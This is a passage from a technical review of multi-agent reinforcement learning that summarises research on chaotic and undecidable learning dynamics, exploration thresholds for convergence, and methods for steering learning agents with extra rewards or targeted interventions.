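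Sato, Akiyama and Farmer showed in 2002 that learning can be chaotic with two learners who have three actions each. They used rock-paper-scissors with a small payoff for ties that differs between the players. According to Hussain and colleagues, who reuse the game in their work on networks, learning is chaotic when one player gains 0.01 from each tie and the other loses 0.05.

Later researchers asked how common such behaviour is. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (Hussain and Belardinelli, 2024) summarises two of the main results. In 2013 Galla and Farmer studied two-player games with random payoffs, using experience-weighted attraction, the learning model that economists fit to human play. They derived a boundary between stable and complex behaviour that depends on how strongly the players' interests conflict and how much the players explore. In 2018 Sanders, Farmer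 and Galla extended the analysis to more players and found that the range of settings in which learning converges seems to vanish as the number of players grows.

These results are averages over random payoffs, and real tasks may have more structure. For example, Leonardos and Piliouras proved that softmax Q-learning dynamics converge in potential games with any number of agents. Chaos is therefore a reasonable concern in a game with many players, but the number of players alone doesn't establish that it will occur.

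### Games that imitate other systems

The Lorenz equations, a simplified three-variable model of moving air, are the best-known example of chaos. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, constructed a game with 11 actions in which the replicator dynamics follow these equations exactly. Both players have the same payoff matrix and start with the same policy, so one list of probabilities describes them both.

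Nobody can predict far ahead which wing the path will be on, but in the long run the path stays on the butterfly and spends a predictable share of its time on each wing. The players' average regret also falls to zero, so an engineer who tracked only regret would see steady improvement and no sign of chaos.

The Lorenz game is one case of a general theorem proved by Andrade and colleagues. The theorem covers any smooth system whose states can be mapped smoothly onto a set of probabilities. For any chosen precision and finite length of time, some matrix game has replicator dynamics that follow the system to that precision for that long. To prove this, they first approximate the system with polynomials and rewrite these as a model of interacting species. They then add variables until each species' growth rate depends linearly on the other species. A known change of coordinates turns this model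 into the replicator dynamics.

Any general theory of how learners behave in games would therefore have to cover almost everything that smooth systems do. The theorem does not show how often such behaviour arises in games that people actually use.

*No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022), by the same researchers, goes further and proves that learning in games can imitate any computer program. The proof takes a flow on a sphere, already known to be capable of any computation, and converts it into the replicator dynamics of a matrix game. The program's input determines the players' starting policy. The path their policy follows as they learn then enters a certain region if and only if the program stops with a certain output.

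No procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Therefore, no procedure can decide, for every starting policy and region in this game, whether the path will ever enter the region. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable.

The proof applies only to replicator dynamics in continuous time, without exploration or noise, in specially constructed games. The paper's upper bound on the number of actions needed is about $10^{17}$, although Andrade and colleagues expect far fewer to be enough. They also point out that the question may be decidable for particular games and learning rules, as it is for the stag hunt.

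For multiplicative weights, which updates in discrete steps, they prove only that it can imitate programs whose outcome is decided within a fixed number of steps. Its possible deviation from the continuous equation grows with time, so their method cannot handle a program that may run forever. Whether the full result holds for discrete learners is an open question.

Andrade and colleagues also conclude that convergence to equilibrium is undecidable in general, because it is a special case of entering a region. This does not follow from the theorem alone, since a special case of an undecidable question can be decidable. Their proof uses regions that represent a program's output and does not show that these regions contain equilibria.

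Undecidability and chaos limit different predictions. Under undecidability, a computer can still forecast one run for any fixed length of time by following the equations, if the starting policy is known exactly. But there is no general method for working out what happens eventually. With chaos, the long-run behaviour may be easy to describe even though the state of one run at a distant time can't be predicted.

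### Many agents and the price of exploration

Enough exploration removes both problems. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, proved that the softmax Q-learning equation converges to a single joint policy in any game if the temperature $T_k$ of every agent $k$ satisfies

$$T_k>\delta(N-1)$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents, and the influence bound $\delta$ is the most that one agent can change the reward for another agent's action by switching its own action. Above the threshold, the pull towards equal probabilities outweighs the agents' influence on one another, so the joint policy keeps getting closer to the equilibrium.

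In the stag hunt, the partner's choice changes the reward for stag from 4 to 1 and does not affect the reward for hare. So $\delta$ is 3, and with two agents the guarantee applies above a temperature of 3. The pair has only one possible outcome above a temperature of about 0.321, so the guarantee requires roughly nine times as much exploration as this game needs, because the theorem has to cover the worst case among all games.

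Exploring this much lowers the agents' rewards. At a temperature of 3, they hunt stag about 44 per cent of the time and earn about 2.7 each. At 0.3, two agents that both start out hunting stag earn about 3.8 each.

The loss can be much larger in a team. Suppose ten agents earn a reward of 1 if all of them choose the right one of two actions, and nothing otherwise. One agent's mistake can lose the others the whole reward, so $\delta$ is 1 and the threshold is 9. Since the two actions never differ in reward by more than 1, the softmax formula keeps each agent's probability of choosing correctly below 53 per cent. The team then behaves predictably but succeeds only about once in 1,000 attempts.

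Hussain and colleagues measured how temperature affects total reward in simulations. In two three-agent games, the learners circled at low temperatures and settled at high ones, but their total reward fell as the temperature rose. The same trend appeared on average across 35 random games with five or seven agents, but not in every game. They also prove that, in games made up of pairwise interactions, no-regret learners that never settle can earn at least as much in total as they would at the equilibrium, provided that their average policies over time approach it. A particular agent may still do worse throughout.

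The threshold grows with $N$ because the theorem allows every agent to affect every other. In a network, each agent may interact with only a few neighbours. Hussain and colleagues prove that agent $k$'s number of neighbours can then replace $N-1$. For games in which each pair of neighbours plays a matrix game and each agent adds up its rewards, they also give an alternative condition:

$$T_k>\tfrac12\,\sigma_I\,\lVert G\rVert_\infty$$

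$\lVert G\rVert_\infty$ is the largest number of neighbours any agent has. $\sigma_I$ measures how far neighbours' interests coincide. It is the largest factor by which the sum of any two neighbours' payoff matrices, one of them transposed, can stretch a vector. It is zero when every pair plays a zero-sum game.

In the Shapley game, a three-action game known for learning that does not settle, $\sigma_I$ is 2. When every agent is connected to every other, the threshold is 14 with 15 agents and 99 with 100. When the agents form a ring, it is 2 in both cases. In simulations, the temperature at which learning settled also rose linearly with the number of agents in the full network and stayed constant in the ring.

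Some of this difference arises because each agent's rewards are added up across its neighbours. An agent with 14 neighbours collects seven times as many payoffs as an agent with two, so it needs a temperature seven times as high to choose as randomly. If every agent received the average payoff per neighbour, the threshold would be 1 in both networks. The full network's higher threshold therefore does not mean that its agents have to behave more randomly.

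A designer can also start above the threshold and lower the temperatures gradually. Hussain and colleagues propose a scheme that repeatedly lowers the temperature of the agent that could gain most by changing its policy alone. When learning no longer settles, the scheme stops and keeps the last joint policy on which learning settled. In 500 random games with 15 agents in a ring, the scheme brought the agents closer to a Nash equilibrium. It needs a coordinator that can observe all the agents and set their temperatures.

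These conditions guarantee convergence but do not show what happens below the threshold. Hussain and Belardinelli approach the question from the other side, with a condition under which learning is unstable. They draw payoffs at random, with mean 0 and variance 1, and assume that every agent has the same number of neighbours and a very large number of actions. The fixed point is unstable if

$$\frac{1}{N_0}<\left\langle\frac{1}{\left|T/\bar x-N_0\Gamma\chi\right|^2}\right\rangle$$

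- $N_0$ is the number of neighbours of each agent.
- $T$ is the shared temperature multiplied by $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of actions.
- $\bar x$ is an action's probability at the fixed point, multiplied by $n$, so it equals 1 when the agent chooses evenly.
- $\Gamma$ is the correlation between neighbours' payoffs, from −1 for zero-sum games to 0 for unrelated payoffs.
- $\chi$ measures how strongly an action's probability responds to a small, lasting change in its payoff.
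- The angle brackets denote an average over the random games.

The condition does not include the total number of agents. For unrelated payoffs, the equations have an exact solution, and in the original units the fixed point becomes unstable when the temperature falls below $\sqrt{eN_0/n}$, where $e\approx2.718$. With 50 actions, this threshold is about 0.33 in a ring of any size, but in a full network it rises from about 0.87 with 15 agents to 1.63 with 50.

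A temperature above this boundary does not guarantee convergence, because the condition only identifies settings that fail. The condition is also exact only in the limit of infinitely many actions, so Hussain and Belardinelli simulated random games with 50 actions and found the same pattern. Adding agents raised the temperature at which every game settled in a full network, but did not change it in a ring. Each run lasted only 75,000 steps, so some slow runs may have counted as failures. The researchers also note that a run that failed to settle may have been cycling rather than chaotic.

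*Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantees to networks in which agents are connected at random. Whether the guarantees hold depends on the exploration rates, the payoffs and the probability that two agents are connected. A designer could therefore make a large system more predictable by limiting contact between agents instead of increasing exploration.

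How predictions fail below the threshold depends on the agents' interests. In competitive network games, *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) proves that learning always converges to a single joint policy if every agent explores at least a little. A seven-agent example shows that exploration by only some agents is not enough. When payoffs are positively correlated, *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) reports that learners below the critical temperature still converge, but to one of several fixed points. The designer can then predict the regime but needs to know the starting policies to predict the outcome.

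### Random noise

All these thresholds come from equations that average out chance, which is safe only if the agents take small steps. Suppose an agent plays matching pennies against a partner that tosses a fair coin. After each play, the agent finds out what both actions would have earned and updates both estimates. The softmax equation predicts that it will settle at even odds. In a real run, the difference between its two estimates never stops fluctuating, and its standard deviation is

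$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}}$$

With a temperature of 0.1 and a step size $\alpha$ of 0.001, one standard deviation moves the probability of heads from 50 to 56 per cent. With a step size of 0.1, it moves the probability to 91 per cent. The equation predicts the average correctly in both cases, but an agent with the larger step size strongly favours one side most of the time. The formula still predicts the spread over many runs, but not which side a given agent favours at a given time.

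When both agents learn, noise can also change their long-run behaviour. Rudd-Jones and colleagues describe quasi-cycles, in which random disturbances keep pushing the agents back into oscillation even though the averaged equation would settle. They also note that chance can move a small population from one equilibrium to another, even if both are stable under the replicator dynamics.

The stag hunt shows how this could happen to two Q-learners. At a temperature of 0.3, the equation has a stable point at 94 per cent stag and an unstable one at about 82 per cent. Suppose an agent with a step size of 0.1 hunts stag twice while its partner hunts hare. Its estimate of stag's value falls from about 3.82 to 3.28, and its probability of hunting stag falls to 72 per cent, below the unstable point. If both agents have such a streak at about the same time, the equation predicts that they will shift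 to hunting hare.

The opposite switch is much less likely, because agents that have settled on hare try stag only about once in 800 plays. Over a long enough run, the pair will probably end up hunting hare, even though the equation predicts they can hunt stag indefinitely. Smaller steps make the switch from stag to hare rarer, so the equation's prediction holds for longer.

### Neural networks

Neural networks add further sources of error. An update for one situation also changes the network's estimates for others, and most deep Q-learners train on random samples of past experience. Rudd-Jones and colleagues therefore analyse recorded training runs instead of deriving an averaged equation. They model training as a coupled random system:

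$$\theta^1_{h+1}=g^1(\theta^1_h,\mathbf s_h,\mathbf a^1_h)+\nu_h,\qquad \theta^2_{h+1}=g^2(\theta^2_h,\mathbf s_h,\mathbf a^2_h)+\nu_h$$

$\theta^i_h$ contains agent $i$'s parameters after $h$ updates, and $g^i$ is its learning rule. The agent learns from the states $\mathbf s_h$ and its own actions $\mathbf a^i_h$ since the last update. The term $\nu_h$ combines the noise from exploration, the environment and the training samples. The two equations are coupled because each agent's actions affect what the other experiences.

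The researchers estimate two main quantities from the recorded paths. For the maximal Lyapunov exponent, they find moments when the system was in nearly the same state and measure how quickly the paths from those moments separate. For the correlation dimension, $D_2$, they calculate the share of pairs of recorded points that lie within a distance $r$ of each other. For small $r$, this share grows in proportion to $r^{D_2}$. If the path is a loop, doubling $r$ doubles the share, so $D_2$ is 1. A single point has dimension 0, and a fractional value above 1 can indicate chaos.

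The study covered the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies, a version of the stag hunt, and chicken, in which each of two agents wants the other to yield but both do badly if neither does. A fifth environment, Simple Spread, requires three agents to cover different landmarks without colliding. The agents learned with tabular Q-learning, a policy gradient method, or independent deep Q-networks, in which each agent trains its own neural network to estimate the value of its actions.

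With small enough steps, tabular Q-learning and the policy gradient method roughly followed the replicator dynamics in the two-action games. Deep Q-networks did not always follow them, even with softmax exploration. In matching pennies, their cycles expanded, whereas the replicator dynamics predict closed loops and the softmax equation predicts an inward spiral. In chicken, they drifted towards defection. From some starting points, they also failed to converge where the replicator dynamics predicted.

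The table gives the measurements for deep Q-networks, averaged over eight random seeds. The spread measures how much the parameters vary in the long run.

| Environment | Spread | Maximal Lyapunov exponent | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.102 | about 0 | 0.438 |
| Matching pennies | 2.351 | 0.039 | 1.154 |
| Stag hunt | 0.553 | about 0 | 0.628 |
| Chicken | 0.118 | about 0 | 0.760 |
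| Simple Spread | 0.956 | about 0 | 0.441 |

Rudd-Jones and colleagues interpret the prisoner's dilemma as convergence to a fixed point and matching pennies as cycling. The numbers alone do not establish either interpretation. By the paper's criteria, convergence should give a negative exponent, while a positive exponent and a fractional dimension above 1 are signs of chaos. With an exponent of 0.039 per step, a small difference would grow tenfold in about 59 steps. But noise also drives neighbouring paths apart, so a small positive exponent is weak evidence of chaos in a random system. The researchers support their interpretation with plots of when the system returned to earlier states. In matching pennies, these returns were regularly spaced, as in a cycle.

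They then varied two settings of the deep Q-networks, again with eight seeds. These agents explored epsilon-greedily, taking a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise the action with the highest estimate. In each run, $\epsilon$ started at 0.9 and decayed to a chosen final value.

In matching pennies, raising the discount factor towards 1 suppressed the cycling. The equation for softmax Q-learning does not predict this, because the discount factor drops out of it in games with one state. The discount factor may matter in practice because a network still has to learn the value of future rewards from its own changing estimates.

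The final exploration rate also had an effect that the softmax equation does not predict. With no exploration at the end, the agents converged to a fixed point. A small amount made them cycle, and larger amounts made the pattern less regular. Under the softmax equation, exploration stops the cycling. When a small change makes the estimates for two actions cross, an epsilon-greedy agent can switch almost entirely from one action to the other, while a softmax agent shifts gradually.

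The fixed point without exploration is also unlikely to be an equilibrium. Once an agent stops exploring, it always takes the action with the highest estimated value. If both agents do this in matching pennies, one of them would gain by switching actions. A designer who checked only for convergence could mistake this fixed point for success.

For deep learners, an averaged equation can therefore be wrong about the regime as well as a single run. A designer can still estimate the regime and the spread of outcomes by training many times, but must repeat this when the settings change. Rudd-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates rely on limited samples, that very large systems take a lot of computation to analyse, and that they have no formal guarantee linking a choice of algorithm to a regime. They propose using the measurements during training, for example to adjust the settings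 or add a reward that discourages cycling, but have not yet tested this.

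## Can agents be steered by changing rewards or intervening?

A designer who cannot predict or set how agents learn can still change what they experience. COIN does this with a reward formula fixed before training, and bifurcation mechanism design does it with a temporary tax that follows a preset schedule. In steering, an outsider watches the agents learn and adjusts an extra reward as their policies change.

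### The steering problem

*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* calls this outsider the mediator. At step $t$ the agents have a joint policy $\pi_t$ and the game gives them rewards $r$. The mediator adds an extra reward $u_t$, and the agents then update:

$$\pi_{t+1}\sim f(\,\cdot\mid\pi_t,\;r+u_t),\qquad 0\le u_t\le U_{\max}$$

Here $f$ is the agents' learning rule, which may involve chance. The agents are "Markovian" because their next policy depends only on their current policy and rewards. An agent that trains on a stored buffer of old experience is not Markovian in this sense.

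After $T$ steps, a goal function $\eta^{\text{goal}}(\pi_{T+1})$ scores the final policy, for example by its distance from a target policy or by the agents' total reward. The cost is the extra reward that the agents expect to collect during those steps, so offering extra reward for an action that no agent takes adds nothing to the cost.

Suppose two agents follow the replicator dynamics in the stag hunt with a step size of 0.01. Each starts with a 50% chance of hunting stag and would drift towards hare. If the mediator adds $u$ to an agent's reward whenever that agent hunts stag, stag is worth $3x-2+u$ more than hare, where $x$ is the probability that the other agent hunts stag. Any added reward above 0.5 therefore reverses the drift. The mediator can stop adding it once both agents hunt stag more than two-thirds of the time.

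| Payment per stag hunt | Updates needed | Total paid to each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 245 | 82 |
| 1 | 95 | 55 |
| 2 | 40 | 46 |

Larger payments cost less in total because the mediator needs them for a much shorter time.

When the mediator knows the learning rule, it can reach a wide range of targets. The paper proves this for natural policy gradient, a learning rule that follows the replicator dynamics when its steps are small. With enough steps and large enough payments, the mediator can bring such agents arbitrarily close to any policy that gives every action some probability. The proof chooses payments that make each action's advantage proportional to $\ln(\pi^*/\pi_t)$, where $\pi^*$ is the target and $\pi_t$ is the agent's current policy. If an agent takes one of two actions half the time and the target is 90 per cent, that action's advantage must exceed the other's by an amount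 proportional to $\ln 9$. This gap shrinks to zero as the agent approaches the target.

The payments may not shrink to zero, because they also have to cancel the game's incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma, when a partner cooperates 90 per cent of the time, defecting earns 1.9 more than cooperating. To keep both agents cooperating at that rate, the mediator has to keep paying an agent 1.9 each time it cooperates.

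### Steering without knowing the learning rule

The mediator often does not know $f$. The paper assumes that it has a finite set $\mathcal F$ of candidate rules that includes the true one, and a simulator for each. It can practise on the simulators as often as it likes, but it has only one attempt with the real agents and cannot reset them. It therefore looks for a steering strategy $\psi$ that does well on average over the candidates. If $C$ is the total cost of the payments, the strategy's score under candidate $f$ is

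$$J_f(\psi)=\beta\,\mathbb E\left[\eta^{\text{goal}}(\pi_{T+1})\right]-\mathbb E\left[C\right]$$

and the mediator chooses the strategy with the highest average score over all the candidates. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the final policy matters relative to the payments. The strategy may use the whole history of policies and payments, since the agents' past responses are the only evidence about their learning rule.

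The set $\mathcal F$ is $(\delta,\tilde T)$-identifiable if some strategy lets the mediator pick out the true rule after $\tilde T$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$, whichever candidate is true. The mediator picks the rule under which the observed updates were most likely. One sufficient condition is that at every joint policy some payment makes all the candidates respond differently, by at least a fixed amount $\zeta$ on a standard measure of distance between distributions. The number of steps needed is then at most of the order of

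$$\frac{1}{\zeta}\ln\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta}$$

Squaring the number of candidates at most doubles the $\ln|\mathcal F|$ part of this bound, but identification can be very slow when candidates respond almost identically. A successful steering strategy exists if the mediator can identify the rule early enough and still reach the target from wherever the agents are by then.

If there are only a few candidates, the mediator can keep a probability for each, update it after every step and choose payments accordingly. The researchers tested this in a stag hunt with two candidates. The agents' learning rates varied randomly around an average of either 0.7 or 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A mediator that sees one learning rate per step and picks the average closer to the mean of those it has seen would be right about 69 per cent of the time after one step and 99 per cent after 22. The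 run lasted 500 steps, so such a mediator would have had ample time to identify the right candidate.

The table gives the share of runs that ended within 0.01 of the best possible score, and the cost, averaged over 25 starting policies.

| Steering strategy | Success, true average 0.7 | Cost | Success, true average 1.0 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for 0.7 | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Designed for 1.0 | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
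| Updates its beliefs | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

A mediator that wrongly assumes the agents learn quickly pays them too little and usually fails to steer them. If it wrongly assumes they learn slowly, it pays more than it needs to. A mediator that updates its beliefs about how fast the agents learn mostly avoids both errors, although it still fails about one time in eight with slow learners.

Tracking a probability for every candidate learning rule is impractical when there are thousands. The paper instead proposes First-Explore-Then-Exploit (FETE), which uses the first $\tilde T$ steps to offer rewards chosen to reveal the agents' learning rule. It then steers the agents as if the most likely rule were known to be correct.

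The test involved ten agents, each with two actions, and the mediator benefited only if all ten chose the first action. Some agents were "avaricious", meaning their learning slowed once the mediator's payments passed a threshold. Each agent had one of two thresholds or none, which gives $3^{10}=59{,}049$ candidate combinations of types. Small payments cannot distinguish the types, because an avaricious agent behaves normally below its threshold.

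FETE identified the agents' types with nearly 100 per cent accuracy after 30 steps, while random payments took more than 300. Random payments are often too small, which would explain the difference. If the mediator draws the payments for the two actions independently, an agent's average payment under its starting policy exceeds the higher threshold only about one time in seven. After 30 steps of exploration, FETE did nearly as well as a mediator that was given the types from the start.

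### Planning payments with a fitted equation

A mediator without a list of candidates can fit an equation to the agents' responses. *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes* (Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues, 2024) does this with SIAR-MPC. It extends SIAR, the method that fits equations of learning to a few observations, and combines it with model predictive control (MPC), a standard planning technique in engineering.

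The mediator first makes small random payments and records how the policies change. SIAR-MPC fits polynomials in both the policies and the payments. The fitted equation must keep probabilities valid and move each agent towards higher reward for every payment the mediator is allowed to make.

The mediator then uses the equation to plan $N$ steps ahead. If $x_n$ is the predicted joint policy, $x^*$ the target and $\omega_n$ the payments, it minimises

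$$\sum_{n=0}^{N}\|x_n-x^*\|^2+\alpha\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\|\omega_n\|^2+\beta\sum_{n=1}^{N}\|\omega_n-\omega_{n-1}\|^2$$

The three terms penalise distance from the target, large payments and abrupt changes in payments. In this formula $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are only weights. The mediator makes the first planned payment, observes the agents' new policies and plans again. Each forecast therefore only needs to be accurate for a short time, which is why the method can work even when learning is chaotic.

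Canyakmaz and colleagues tested SIAR-MPC on the stag hunt with the payoffs in this report, using agents that followed the replicator dynamics. In one run, one agent began by hunting stag 40 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. After four observations, SIAR-MPC steered both to hunt stag almost always. The researchers then repeated the test from 100 starting points and compared SIAR-MPC with two other ways of fitting the equation. SINDYc, a version of SINDy that allows for payments, uses no knowledge of games. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) treats violations of the same constraints as errors to reduce during training.

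| Method | Stag hunt: final error | Cost | Matching pennies: final error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIAR-MPC | 0.0002 | 50 | 0.10 | 226 |
| PINN | 0.66 | 1,090 | 0.20 | 269 |
| SINDYc | 0.78 | 1,270 | 0.28 | 3 billion |

The error is the average distance between an agent's final probability and the target. In matching pennies, the agents followed the log-barrier dynamics, which no polynomial matches exactly, and SIAR-MPC left them on average about ten percentage points from the target of playing each side half the time. The stag hunt was an easier test because its agents followed the replicator dynamics, which are polynomial. In another example, the method used 11 observations to steer chaotic learners in rock-paper-scissors towards playing each move a third of the time.

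*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* reports that FETE left much smaller gaps than an adaptation of SIAR-MPC in the test with avaricious agents. The adaptation kept only SIAR-MPC's random exploration and replaced its fitting and planning steps, so the test does not compare the two complete methods. The result is still evidence for choosing exploratory payments carefully.

### Steering agents with neural networks

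The same paper tested steering on neural networks in a three-by-three grid version of the stag hunt, where the agents received images and learned with PPO. The mediator, another neural network, received only recordings of recent play and set bonuses for reaching the stag or the hares, alone or together. Without steering, the agents pursued the hares, but with it they learned to reach the stag together.

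A mediator can therefore steer agents whose policies nobody can interpret. But its own network is just as opaque, and it had to be trained first on simulated agents with a known learning rule.

### Intervening on a single agent

Guiding every agent in a large team may be impractical. In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) guide one agent and rely on the others to adapt to it. They represent the agents' decisions in a diagram that shows whose best choice depends on whose policy. If two agents depend on each other, the diagram contains a cycle, and agents that learn separately may settle on incompatible policies. According to their analysis, guiding one agent can break the cycle.

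Pre-Strategy Intervention (PSI) gives one chosen agent an extra reward for some additional behaviour, while all agents keep the reward for the team's task. It also adds a small network that takes the agent's observation and latest extra reward and passes a guidance signal to the agent's main network.

Liu and colleagues tested PSI in two environments. In Simple Spread, the landmark task for three agents, the chosen agent earned more the closer it stayed to one particular landmark. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and share a limited supply of hints. If a teammate held a 5 that nobody had hinted at, the chosen player lost reward for giving a hint about anything else. Human players conventionally hint at 5s because there is only one of each colour.

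The researchers added PSI to several standard algorithms and ran each version with five seeds. They published the scores as graphs, which allow several comparisons.

- In Simple Spread, independent Q-learners with PSI did about as well on the task as VDN, which trains the team together.
- Agents that received the extra reward without the additional network learned the extra behaviour but did worse at the team's task.
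- Guiding every agent gave similar task scores to guiding one, but the agents followed the Hanabi convention less well.
- PSI scored higher on the task than LIIR and LAIES, two methods that give every agent an additional reward but do not teach a chosen convention.

The comparison with LIIR and LAIES partly measures the value of human knowledge, because only PSI received a useful convention. In Simple Spread, the fixed landmark probably helps because once one agent always goes to the same landmark, the other two have only two left to divide.

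The choice of which agent to guide can also matter. In a team with one agent five times as fast as the others, guiding one of the slower agents improved the final score slightly more than guiding the fast one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty was coordination between the two slower agents.

PSI's benefits were sensitive to noise in the players' beliefs about their cards. With a different Hanabi convention, PSI still helped when the same noise was present in both training and testing. When a tenth as much noise was present only in testing, PSI no longer had a clear advantage over the strongest ordinary version, in which the agents shared one network.

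Guiding only one agent is not necessarily cheaper either. In the earlier stag hunt, suppose the mediator pays just one agent 2 each time it hunts stag. The mediator has to keep paying for about 100 updates before the partner is sure to follow, for a total of 134. Paying both agents takes 40 updates and costs 92.

### Learning a reward from judgements of the group

A designer may know what a good outcome looks like without knowing which actions to reward. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Multi-Agent Reward Prediction (MARP), which scores whole episodes and trains a neural network to predict a reward for each action. The agents then learn from these predictions instead of the game's own rewards.

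To train the network, MARP compares pairs of episodes. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the sums of the predicted rewards in two episodes. The probability the model gives to the first being better is

$$P(1\succ2)=\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}$$

If the sums are 12 and 10, the model gives the first episode an 88 per cent chance of being better. Training adjusts the predictions until these probabilities agree with the actual ranking. One version of MARP compares the combined experience of all the agents, while the other compares individual agents' experience and labels each with the result of its whole group.

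Caftory and colleagues tested MARP on five agents in the Harvest game. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so agents that pick everything destroy their own food supply. Agents can also "tag" each other, which removes the target from play for a while. Four measures describe the group: efficiency (total harvest), equality, sustainability (how late in the episode agents collect apples on average) and peace (the share of time that agents are not out of play). If $R^i$ is the harvest of agent $i$ and there are $N$ agents, equality is

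$$E=1-\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|R^i-R^j|}{2N\sum_i R^i}$$

With five agents, it is 1 if all harvest the same amount and 0.2 if one agent takes everything.

PPO agents that learned from the game's own reward over-harvested and never recovered. With MARP set to maximise efficiency, both versions of MARP led to stable cooperation over five runs, but equality fell during training under the version that compared individual agents. When the researchers changed the score to efficiency multiplied by equality, both versions kept equality high without reducing efficiency. Adding peace or sustainability to the score improved that measure too.

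PPO was a weak baseline in this game. Deep Q-networks that learned from the original reward eventually found sustainable strategies, but they needed far more training. The published comparison shows only a single run. The researchers tested only one game and used a programmed score instead of people's judgements. They present MARP as a proof of concept.

The learned reward is only partly interpretable. In the version that compared whole groups, the model gave less reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one surrounded by others, which makes sense as a way to protect regrowth. The version that compared individual agents also produced cooperation, but it showed no significant difference between the two rewards. Caftory and colleagues do not claim that the model finds the correct or only way to divide a group's score among individual actions.

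### Access, targets and exploitation

All these methods need access to the agents' rewards while the agents learn. MARP needs the most access because it replaces the reward entirely, which only someone who controls the training can do. SIAR-MPC only adds payments, but it requires knowing the game's payoffs and observing the agents' exact probabilities. A regulator could offer payments to trading programs owned by different firms, but it would probably not see their policies.

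The methods also optimise whatever target the designer sets. If the target is efficiency multiplied by equality, a group with an efficiency of 10 and an equality of 0.5 scores the same as one with an efficiency of 5 and an equality of 1. The second group harvests half as much, and the designer may not consider the two equally good. Agents that do nothing would easily meet a target of peace alone.

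Agents may also learn to exploit the payments. Suppose the mediator pays each agent 2 every time it hunts stag, and stops when both agents hunt stag more than two thirds of the time. If both stay at 60 per cent, each earns 4.08 per play on average for as long as the payments last. At the target, without payments, each would earn 4. Agents that planned ahead could earn more by never reaching the target.

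Markovian agents cannot do this deliberately, because they respond only to current rewards. Even the avaricious agents only slow down when payments are high. According to *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, a 2023 steering paper by Brian Hu Zhang and colleagues allows more adversarial behaviour, assuming only that agents have no regret in the long run. That assumption rules out the trick above, since each agent would earn 4.80 by always hunting stag while its partner stayed at 60 per cent.

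Learning agents can exploit incentives in practice. Caftory and colleagues cite the AI Economist, a simulation in which a planner learned to set taxes while other agents learned to work and trade. Those agents found ways to game the taxes.

### After the payments stop

If the agents stop learning when the payments stop, their policies do not change. If they keep learning, the outcome depends on whether the target is stable under the original rewards. The experiments above measure behaviour during steering or at its end, so the evidence for what happens afterwards comes mainly from the equations.

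In the stag hunt, the effect of steering can last after the mediator stops paying. Agents that follow the replicator dynamics continue towards stag once both hunt it more than two thirds of the time. Q-learners at a temperature of 0.3 have to pass about 82 per cent before the payments stop. At a temperature of 1, they go back to hunting stag about one time in five, however close to the target they were.

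In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation does not last after the payments stop. With a step size of 0.01, two agents that cooperate 99 per cent of the time fall to 50 per cent after about 250 updates without payments.

Canyakmaz and colleagues point out that zero-sum games also lack a target that agents would approach without steering. In matching pennies, once the mediator stops intervening, agents that follow the replicator dynamics go back to circling the equilibrium at the distance where the mediator left them. If they update in discrete steps of size 0.1, that distance doubles about every 550 updates while it is small.

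Removing the extra reward is also a problem for the deep-learning methods. In PSI, the guided agent's network takes the latest extra reward as an input, so removing it changes what the network receives as well as what it learns. A designer could keep supplying this input after training, at least where the agent can calculate it from its own observations. In MARP, going back to the original reward would restore the incentives under which PPO agents over-harvested.

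A mediator can sometimes keep an offer of payment in place at almost no cost. In the stag hunt, it could promise 2 to any agent that hunts stag while its partner hunts hare. Hunting stag alone would then earn 3, the same as hunting hare, and hunting stag together would still earn 4. If both agents started out equally likely to hunt stag or hare and learned with a step size of 0.01, the mediator would pay each about 139 in total, and the payments would fade as both learned to hunt stag. The promise could then stay in force to protect against later mistakes. No such promise works in the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent gains 2 by defecting against a cooperative partner, so the mediator would have to keep paying even when both agents cooperated.

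## Can agents be trained to be predictable to partners and people?

A designer can also train agents directly for predictability by changing what each agent maximises. A readable policy, such as a decision tree, helps only someone who can inspect it, and steering requires an outsider who can change the agents' rewards. A teammate, an unfamiliar partner or a person should be able to anticipate what an agent trained to be predictable will do without inspecting its policy or changing its rewards.

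### Acting as teammates expect

Roy, Barde and colleagues (2019), in *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added terms of this kind to MADDPG, which shares the agents' observations and actions during training. In their first method, TeamReg, each agent predicts its teammates' actions from its own observation. If $a_j$ is agent $j$'s action and $\hat a_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s prediction of it, agent $i$ maximises

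$$J_i-\lambda_1\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbb E\|a_j-\hat a_{ij}\|^2-\lambda_2\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbb E\|a_i-\hat a_{ji}\|^2$$

$J_i$ is the agent's expected reward. The weight $\lambda_1$ applies to the agent's errors in predicting its teammates, and $\lambda_2$ to their errors in predicting it. The agent only learns to predict its teammates if $\lambda_2$ is zero, but a positive $\lambda_2$ also makes it shift its actions towards what they expect.

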